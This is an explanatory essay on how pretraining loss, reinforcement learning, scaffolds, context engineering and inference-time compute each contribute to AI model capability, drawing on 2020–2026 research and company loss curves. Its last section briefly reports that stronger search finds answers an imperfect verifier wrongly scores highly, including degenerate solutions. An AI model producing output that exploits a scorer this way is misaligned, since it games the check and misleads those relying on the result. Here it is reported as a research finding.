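# Scaffolding, context engineering and inference-time scaling: how much they add to larger AI models

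## What are the parts of an AI system that can be improved?

An AI system that answers questions or writes software consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set during training and which then stay the same for every user. The surrounding software determines what text goes into the model, how long the model runs and what happens to the output. Developers can improve the system by changing the weights or by using the same weights differently.

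Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug in an online shop. The shop promises a discount on orders of ten items or more, but customers who order exactly ten pay full price because one line of code tests whether the count is greater than ten. Fixing the bug takes knowledge of programming, reasoning from the complaint to the cause, tools to open and edit files, and the right file out of perhaps thousands. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026) gives a rough division of labour in which pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply that knowledge.

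### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits a huge body of text into tokens, each usually a short word or part of a word. Training software runs the text through the model, which gives a probability to each possible next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and were pretrained on trillions of tokens of text. Text on that scale contains many discount rules and many comparisons like the faulty one in the shop's code.

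Researchers score a pretrained model by its log-perplexity on text that they kept out of training:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens to predict, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the actual second token given everything before it, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. This quantity is also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss, and lower values are better.

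A model predicting the sentence "The loop stops early", with each word counted as one token, might give "loop" a probability of 0.05 after "The", "stops" 0.20 after "The loop", and "early" 0.10 after "The loop stops". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 2.30, and their average is 2.30. Raising e to that average gives a perplexity of 10, which means the model did as well, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every correct token twice the probability would have an average of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5.

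Prediction in this sense is the same task as compression. An efficient code gives short labels to likely tokens and long labels to unlikely ones. A model with a log-perplexity of 2.30 could therefore store this sentence in about 3.3 bits per token, and the better model in about 2.3. For this reason, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He also argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

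The number measures prediction, not success at tasks, so it cannot show directly whether a model will find the shop's bug. It also changes with the text and the tokenizer, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer tokens to predict, but each is harder, so the average per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. Comparisons are safest on one fixed set of text. OpenAI's published figures, which Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, cover 13 models on a single held-out set from the company's own code.

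### How loss falls with computing

More training compute lowers the loss in a fairly regular way. The usual formula, a scaling law, is

L(C) = L_min + a·C^(−b)

where C is the training compute, L(C) is the loss that the model reaches with it, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. L_min is a floor. Text is never fully predictable (nothing in the shop's code determines the name of the next customer), so even a perfect model would have some loss left. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called the floor the irreducible loss and the rest, a·C^(−b), the reducible loss.

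For language, b is small. With b = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.891, a reduction of about 11%. A hundredfold increase removes about 21%, and halving the reducible loss would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million times. These figures hold only while a and b stay constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical fit whose slope can differ between experimental regimes. Better data or training methods can also lower the loss without any increase in C.

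A larger model can be noticeably more capable even if its loss is only slightly lower. Henighan and colleagues further trained image-predicting models to classify pictures, and classification kept improving with model size even where prediction loss had almost levelled off.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.050. Their formula had no floor (L_min), though they expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero. Henighan and colleagues added a floor later that year. The new formula fitted images and video well, but they could not get a usable estimate of the floor for language, even from the largest language models of the time. In those early language fits, L_min is therefore zero, and the 11% applies to the whole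 loss.

A developer with a fixed compute budget also has to choose between a bigger model and more training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that, for the same increase in compute, parameters and tokens should each grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

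The disagreement came partly from how the 2020 team measured short training runs. They used one schedule for all models and measured the loss partway through, but a run stopped halfway through a long schedule scores worse than one planned to end at that point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the same explanation and turns the 2022 result into a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

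### Costs that fall once and costs that fall at every use

Pretraining changes the weights, and the developer pays for it once. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a developer can usually afford to train a large model only once, and that the energy cost of training is spread over the model's later use. If a coding assistant gains a million new customers, its pretraining bill stays the same and each customer's share shrinks.

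Running a model takes computation beyond what training used, and the total grows with every request. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token in use, compared with 6N in training. Chinchilla therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token in use, and Gopher about 560 billion. At these rates, the computation spent running a model exceeds that spent training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, or 4.2 trillion tokens for Chinchilla. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the extra computation that long inputs require.

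Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but this rule leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that some developers therefore train a small model on far more text than this, which raises the one-time cost of training but makes each use cheaper.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

After pretraining, the model can continue any text plausibly, including buggy code. Reinforcement learning (RL) pushes it towards output that works. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program rates the attempts, and training software adjusts the weights to make whatever led to the successful attempts more likely. RL suits programming because the scorer can be a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the software does what it should. For a bug like the shop's, the model might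 produce a hundred different repairs, and training would reinforce the behaviour that led to the ones that pass.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He also stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. A developer could use RL to make the assistant much better at fixing bugs without changing its log-perplexity, which is why Mowshowitz says the measure misses at least half the picture.

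RL changes the weights and, like pretraining, uses compute once. Both use part of the training compute, as the research group Epoch AI explains in an analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.

A reasoning model has been trained with RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. For the shop's bug, it might go through the discount rule, try orders of nine, ten and eleven items, and notice that only the order of ten goes wrong. Training is a one-time cost, but the user or the provider pays for the tokens in the chain of thought every time the model answers.

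### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computing that a trained model uses when it runs. Inference scaling means using more of it on a task to get a better result, without changing the model's weights. If the assistant runs on a model the size of Chinchilla, writing a 300-token repair straight away takes about 42 trillion operations. Writing 6,000 tokens of reasoning first raises the total to about 882 trillion, or 21 times as much, and the next bug requires that much again.

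Many providers let the customer choose how much inference compute a model uses. For example, the *OpenAI* page from Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, has separate entries for GPT-6.2 Astra at its "high", "xhigh" and "max" settings. A system can also use inference compute to make several separate attempts at the same task. It then needs a verifier, which is anything that checks a proposed answer, to pick one of them. For code, the verifier can be the same sort of test suite that supplied the scores in RL, but here it selects an answer without training the model.

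### The scaffold

A model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open the shop's files or run the tests. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that lets it do such things. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues define scaffolds broadly, as software and tooling that models interact with and that improves how they operate or gives them new capabilities. Their list includes tools such as a command line or a search function, memory management, standing instructions, written guides to particular kinds of task, calls to other models, steps in which the model criticises its own work, and voting among several answers.

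In the bug example, the scaffold sends the model the programmer's request with a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to search the code for the word "discount". The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model then outputs a request to open a file, and after that an edit. The scaffold makes the edit, runs the test suite and returns the result. This cycle repeats until all the tests pass, and then the scaffold reports back to the programmer. A model and a scaffold that work towards a goal over many steps in this way form an agent. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

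A scaffold leaves the weights unchanged. Its developers write it once, but each turn of the loop runs the model again, so a repair in twenty steps uses much more inference compute than a single answer. The division between scaffold and weights is not perfectly clean. When OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, it wrote that it had trained them to reason about when and how to use tools. The tools are part of the scaffold, but the skill in using them came from training and is in the weights.

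### The context window

At each step the model works only from its weights and its context, which is the text it is given as tokens. For the coding assistant, the context holds the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the programmer's request, any files opened so far and the results of every search and test. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, 131,072 for gpt-oss. The complete code of a large shop would not fit. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens grows, so filling the window has a drawback even when everything fits.

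Context engineering means choosing and maintaining what is in the context window at each step. For this bug, a good selection would be the customer's complaint, the file with the discount rule and the latest test result. When a long session nears the window's limit, the scaffold can use compaction, which replaces the history with a short summary. It can also hand part of the job to a subagent, a separate model run with its own window. Anthropic describes subagents that each use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

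None of this changes the weights. By contrast, the developer has to build a larger window into the model, and pays for that once. Context costs money each time it is used, because the model has to process everything in the window, and compaction and subagents add more model runs. Careful selection can also reduce the cost, because a step that leaves out forty irrelevant files has fewer tokens to process.

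Do longer thinking, tools, scaffolds and well-chosen context only amplify the underlying model, so that their gains cannot grow far unless the model improves? Or are they a new source of progress that would keep producing gains as developers scaled it up, even if the model never changed?

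## Did progress move away from pretraining?

By the end of 2024, many people in the AI industry believed that pretraining was reaching its limits. In November the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In December Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He compared text to a fossil fuel, because computing keeps growing while there is only one internet. He said that pretraining as the field knew it would end, and named agents, synthetic data (text that models generate for training) and inference compute as possible successors.

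This worry had a basis in the scaling laws, under which compute-optimal training needs about 3.2 times as much text for every tenfold increase in compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10^27 needs about 58 trillion. Developers need even more if they train a smaller model on extra text to make it cheaper to run.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model, and developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it was not a reasoning model and would not crush benchmarks. It scored below cheaper reasoning models on hard mathematics and coding tests, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API that July.

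This disappointment had two possible explanations. Larger pretraining runs might have stopped improving models, or they might still have improved them, but by less per dollar than RL did. Outsiders could not tell which, because AI companies almost never published their pretraining loss.

### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining and before RL), from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased internal model. He accepted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, because he wants developers to use the numbers when setting shared safety limits.

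On the held-out set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for GPT-4.5 at about 0.876. From GPT-5.3 onwards it dropped quickly, to below 0.8.

Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to 37%, 0.91 to 40% and 0.76 to 47%. These differences compound over a passage. For 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text a probability about 3.3 million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

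Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted the trend with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The average probability of the correct token therefore grew by about 2% a year and then by about 17% a year, in relative terms. They left the internal model out of the fit.

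The slow rate combines two very different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as much as the fitted line falls in three and a half years, and then barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The chart orders models by release date, and a company can build several releases on one base model. The nearly equal points may therefore mean that OpenAI kept reusing a base, not that it repeatedly failed to train a better one.

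A change of tokenizer could also have hidden some progress during the flat stretch. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's switch to a newer tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary than the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used. Suppose, for illustration, that the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 at predicting the whole text would then score about 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's score of about 0.90 would be about 0.86 on the older tokenizer, so the chart would understate its improvement over GPT-4. The switch came in 2024, so it cannot account for the drop in 2026.

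Commentators drew different lessons from the same chart. Raschka took it as confirmation that pretraining had never plateaued. He thinks it had become boring work, while RL for reasoning and the software around models took most of the attention. Mowshowitz concluded that progress from 2023 to late 2025, at OpenAI at least, came almost entirely from post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. Both can be right, because pretraining can still work even if one company gains little from it for a time. That leaves the question of how much models improved in the years when their pretrained base did not.

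### Better models on the same base

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan answered Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, and its lowest point is a model that Anthropic uses internally but has not released. Loss falls over time at both companies, but each measures it on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

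Kaplan's post is also the source of a widely repeated comparison between GPT-4o and o3. The losses come from OpenAI, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmark results into one number. The table gives the figures Faisal reports, with probabilities calculated from the losses.

| OpenAI model | Release | Pretraining loss | Average probability of the correct token | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
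|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.90 | 41% | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.90 | 41% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.90 | 41% | 149 |

The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all lie between 0.902 and 0.904, so their base models were about equally strong, but the finished GPT-4o and o3 were 22 points apart. At Epoch's frontier trend of 16.6 points a year, that gap would take roughly sixteen months to cover, and OpenAI covered it in eleven. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to RL. This comparison can't separate the effect of RL from that of o3's longer chains of thought or anything else OpenAI changed between the two releases. A better base model was not the cause, as far as this loss measures the base.

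Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (which many users call 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 is the most useful row for the old dispute about whether pretraining had stopped yielding gains. It had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher without being trained as a reasoning model, though part of that gain may come from other improvements in its later training. Still, a bigger pretraining run produced a better predictor and a more capable model, just when many people thought such runs no longer helped. But o1, on a weaker base, scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-4.5, and o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes more generally that a low loss tends to guarantee a minimum level of ability but doesn't limit how capable a model can be. He still considers loss an excellent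 research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be.

The scores should be read with some caution, because Anthropic has its own version of the index. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he could not get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch's. Developers train heavily on coding with RL, so an index that gives more weight to coding could make the gains from RL look larger. The o3 score is at least plausible on Epoch's scale, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5.2, released eight months after o3, at 152.

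Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, at about the time when reasoning models appeared and the leading developers turned to RL. Several changes arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier RL, more inference compute and visible reasoning, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the speed-up. One of the report's four measures shows no acceleration. It uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The report suggests that recent RL has not focused on conditions like these. If that is right, the speed-up was strongest on the kinds of task that developers trained for.

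The timing also differs between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. The slope of OpenAI's ECI scores roughly doubled that year, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic sped up because it began large-scale RL for reasoning a year after OpenAI. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping to develop AI.

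Beyond these two companies, open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a more systematic test, because outsiders can measure the loss themselves. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and fitted a formula of this form:

ECI = α + β·L + γ·t

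Here L is the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted to remove the effect of the tokenizer, t is the finished model's release date, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. γ is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well, estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52% of their improvement (35% to 75%) did not depend on lower log-perplexity.

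The formula fits the data well, accounting for 90% of the variation in scores. But γ includes the effect of everything that changed over time, which could include developers copying the behaviour of stronger models or aiming their training at popular benchmarks. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to companies that keep their weights private. For open-weight models, progress did not move away from pretraining in 2025 and 2026. Roughly half of it was associated with better base models, and half came from elsewhere. By contrast, OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o3 came with no change in loss.

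OpenAI's 2026 models are the reverse case, in which the loss fell fast. GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch's index in December 2025, with a confidence interval of 149 to 157. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That 14-point gain is broadly in line with the earlier frontier trend of 16.6 points a year, not a sevenfold acceleration. The index may have little room left for higher scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Or a lower loss on code may convert into benchmark points more slowly than large-scale RL did when it was new.

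### Could the drop in 2026 be an artefact?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes partly from how the company measured it. The test set consists of code, and recent models train with more emphasis on code. A developer that doubled the share of code in its training mix would probably see the loss on held-out code fall, even if the model predicted nothing else better. Raschka, who takes the chart at face value, lists this adjustment, "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix", as a possible source of future gains. Such a gain would benefit a company that sells coding agents, but it would be narrower than a rise in general intelligence.

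Ivanov tested part of this objection. He computed the loss of the open-weight models he studied on three mixtures of text (web, code and miscellaneous), all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and his estimate of progress at a fixed loss was much the same on each. He concludes that the choice of code matters little. However, the models came from companies other than OpenAI, and their losses agreed less closely on single datasets than on mixtures, which matters because OpenAI used a single source.

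*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that evaluations usually report one perplexity for a single block of held-out data, although any such block mixes many kinds of language. The paper introduces a benchmark that measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains. Similar figures for OpenAI's models would show whether the fall in 2026 extends to law, medicine and fiction or stays mostly within software.

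OpenAI also admits that its held-out set is small, as Mowshowitz reports. A few odd files can therefore shift any single score, but they distort comparisons between models less because every model faces the same files. Differences in the third decimal place, such as 0.902 versus 0.904, probably mean nothing. A fall of a tenth over several models in a row is too large and consistent to be a sampling accident. Mowshowitz doubts that the chart's shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be. Most likely, OpenAI's base models improved sharply in 2026, and a chart based only on code may overstate how far the improvement extends.

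### Why the loss fell again

More compute, better data and better algorithms (the design of the model and its training procedure) can each lower pretraining loss. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, a version OpenAI has not published. This would largely separate the effect of compute from the other two, because extra compute moves a model along the scaling curve, while better data or algorithms shift the whole curve down.

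By a rough calculation, reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.80 takes about ten times the compute, or an equivalent gain in efficiency. This assumes the exponent of 0.05 that OpenAI's researchers estimated in 2020 and no floor on the loss. If 0.4 of the loss were irreducible and the exponent stayed the same, the same reduction would take almost ninety times the compute. The exponent also came from ordinary text and much smaller models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the right values for its code.

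In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw proposes that the bend in the curve came from the release of delayed work, which would require no new discovery. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By many accounts, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. gw suggests that the company fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then quickly used the computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for another large run. Outsiders usually estimate that such a run takes three to four months.

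gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the null hypothesis, the default that any other explanation should have to beat, and faults METR for leaving it out. Several other facts fit it. OpenAI itself says that GPT-6 Astra combines years of research and big bets in pretraining, RL and alignment. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 score about the same on loss, so part of the steep fall only brought OpenAI's regular models back to where its most expensive one had been in early 2025. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI systems are speeding up the research itself, it should not. The months since February 2026 are too few to decide between the two.

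Anthropic's figures suggest that efficiency has also mattered a great deal. On the day Kaplan published the loss curve, his co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. Faisal reports that this is far below what outsiders had assumed, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. That limit is still about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022. But Anthropic's loss has kept falling on smaller budgets than expected, so the company must be getting more out of each operation.

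In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to find out where such efficiency comes from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, which fixes the architecture and training settings, and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from 2025. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for useful pages. They then trained models on many combinations of recipe and text, using different amounts of compute.

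They ranked the results by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because losses can't be compared between models trained on different text. With a budget of 10^19 operations, six years of better data had the same effect as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. The two kinds of improvement hardly interacted, and a statistical model that simply adds their effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. Together they amount to about a 44-fold increase over six years, or a little under a doubling every year.

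The 12-fold gain from data came almost entirely from better quality. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, which is less text than even OpenWebText contains. The newer collections therefore helped because they held better pages. Their greater size could have mattered little, whereas the worry about peak data was about quantity.

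The doubling also gives a rough test of gw's explanation. Over two years, it multiplies efficiency by about 3.5. If OpenAI's fall from 0.90 to 0.80 took the equivalent of ten times the compute, a stored-up 3.5-fold efficiency gain would leave about a threefold increase in actual compute to explain the rest. Neither increase is extraordinary. If the loss has a substantial floor, the same calculation would leave a gap of about 25-fold, and the delayed-work explanation would then need much more new compute or much better research.

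Patel and Han warn against applying their ratio to the largest models. A training run of 10^26 operations is ten million times their largest budget. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering may hurt it because the developer then has to train it on the remaining text dozens of times. They estimate that the leading models use up to 100 times more training text than the compute-optimal rule suggests.

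They also think that a comparison at fixed compute undervalues work on models. Much of that work makes larger runs possible by keeping training stable across hundreds of thousands of chips or preventing it from running out of memory. No experiment at 10^19 operations can measure that benefit. Their study is good evidence that data explained most of the efficiency gains in small public models up to 2025, but weak evidence about how OpenAI's loss fell in 2026.

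Their result revives Sutskever's worry in a different form. If pretraining has advanced mainly through better text, further progress depends on whether developers can keep improving that text, and filtering a fixed internet can improve it only up to a point. Synthetic data might extend the gains. Patel and Han did not test this, and they say they have no active reason to expect the gains to stall. They also cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like the kind that automated researchers could find by training on different mixtures and keeping whichever worked best.

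## How does more computing at answer time improve results?

Among other changes, o3 used more computing for each answer than GPT-4o did. A developer can use extra computing to let one run of the model think for longer, make many attempts at the same problem, search for an answer step by step, have the model revise its own draft, or divide the work among several agents. Each method produces far more text than a single short answer would, so the developer also needs a way to separate the good text from the bad.

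### One longer chain of thought

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. To answer 47 × 68 without writing out any steps, it must choose the first digit in one pass through its weights. If it first writes 47 × 60 = 2,820 and 47 × 8 = 376, it can add the two results from its context to get 3,196. A chain of thought gives the model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. In a long chain, it can also check a result, notice a contradiction and return to an earlier step. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning to use long chains well, so gains from longer thinking come partly from that training.

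The drawback of a long chain is waiting time, because a model writes it one token after another, whereas separate attempts can run side by side. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared the two on 500 competition mathematics problems, using the reasoning model s1.1-32B. One long chain needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy than a vote among several shorter chains, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

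### Many attempts at the same problem

A model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can get a different answer each time. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing a certain kind of bug on each attempt (p = 0.05). Twenty independent attempts all fail with probability 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. With p = 0.0001, a hundred attempts give only a 1% chance, and reaching 64% would take more than 10,000. A better model can need far fewer attempts. If it raised p from 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance.

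*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, rises with the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% coverage with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt.

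The simple formula predicts an even larger gain. If every bug had p = 0.159, twenty attempts would have solved 97% of them, yet 44% were still unsolved after 250. The value 0.159 is an average over bugs that the model fixes easily and bugs that it almost never fixes. With the small model Gemma-2B, Brown and colleagues raised the share of competitive programming problems solved at least once from 0.02% to 7.1% by making 10,000 attempts at each. Equal odds on every problem would have given 86%. Eight models from the older Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts.

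Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k attempts often follows c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where a and b are negative constants fitted to the data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why this pattern arises, given that the chance of failing every attempt at any single problem should shrink exponentially. Coverage across a mixture of problems grows more slowly because the easy ones are solved early, and those that remain have a smaller and smaller chance p of being solved on each attempt. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar share of solved problems, so each gain takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before.

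### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the generated answers is correct, but a user also needs to know which one is correct.

Take a verifier that accepts every right answer but also lets through 5% of wrong ones. With p = 0.05, a thousand attempts contain about 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones. The verifier accepts the 50 right ones and about 48 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. In general,

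share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f·(1 − p))

where f is the fraction of wrong answers that the verifier passes. The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but a system that returns the first accepted answer will be right at most 51% of the time here, however long it runs. With p = 0.0001 and the same verifier, about 500 wrong answers pass for every right one. Getting back to half would require a verifier that passes only one wrong answer in 10,000. The harder the problem is for the model, the better the checking has to be.

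Real verifiers also make the same errors repeatedly. If the test suite for the online shop only includes orders of nine and eleven items, the original faulty comparison passes every time.

When questions have short answers, such as a number, a system can return its most common answer without using a verifier. Majority voting works even if the right answer appears in only 30% of attempts, as long as the other 70% are spread over many different mistakes. If one particular mistake appears in 35% of attempts, voting will tend to select it, and extra attempts only make that outcome more certain. The accuracy of voting is therefore limited to the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) report that voting raised the score of Minerva, a mathematics model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, and that such gains flatten before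 100 samples.

Brown and colleagues saw the same ceiling on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to pick out the right answers by voting and with reward models, which are trained to score answers. The most any of these methods gained from the extra attempts was a rise in accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%. With that method, the system still returned a wrong answer to more than half of the problems.

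Extra computing helps most with code that has a good test suite and proofs in a formal language, because checking them takes little computing and is rarely wrong. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents also gain most from extra compute where they can check their own work, for instance by running code, and gain little where feedback is weak or missing.

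### Search and revision

A system can also check an answer before it is finished. If a model gets each step of a ten-step solution right 80% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the chance that at least one of two complete attempts succeeds is about 20%. If the model instead tried each step twice, and a perfect verifier judged every step as it was written, each step would succeed 96% of the time and the whole solution 66% of the time, for the same amount of writing.

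In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this advantage remains when the verifier is imperfect. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on 500 competition mathematics problems and trained a process reward model, which estimates after each step how likely the solution is to end up correct. Their main method, beam search, samples several possible opening steps, keeps those with the highest scores, samples several continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete.

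With little computing, beam search clearly beat best-of-N, which samples N complete answers and returns the one the verifier scores highest. As computing increased, beam search's advantage shrank, and best-of-N often did better. A more elaborate search, which wrote out further steps before judging each one, generally did worse with the same amount of computing. A stronger search is also more likely to find answers that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Some of the top-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had shrunk to one or two steps.

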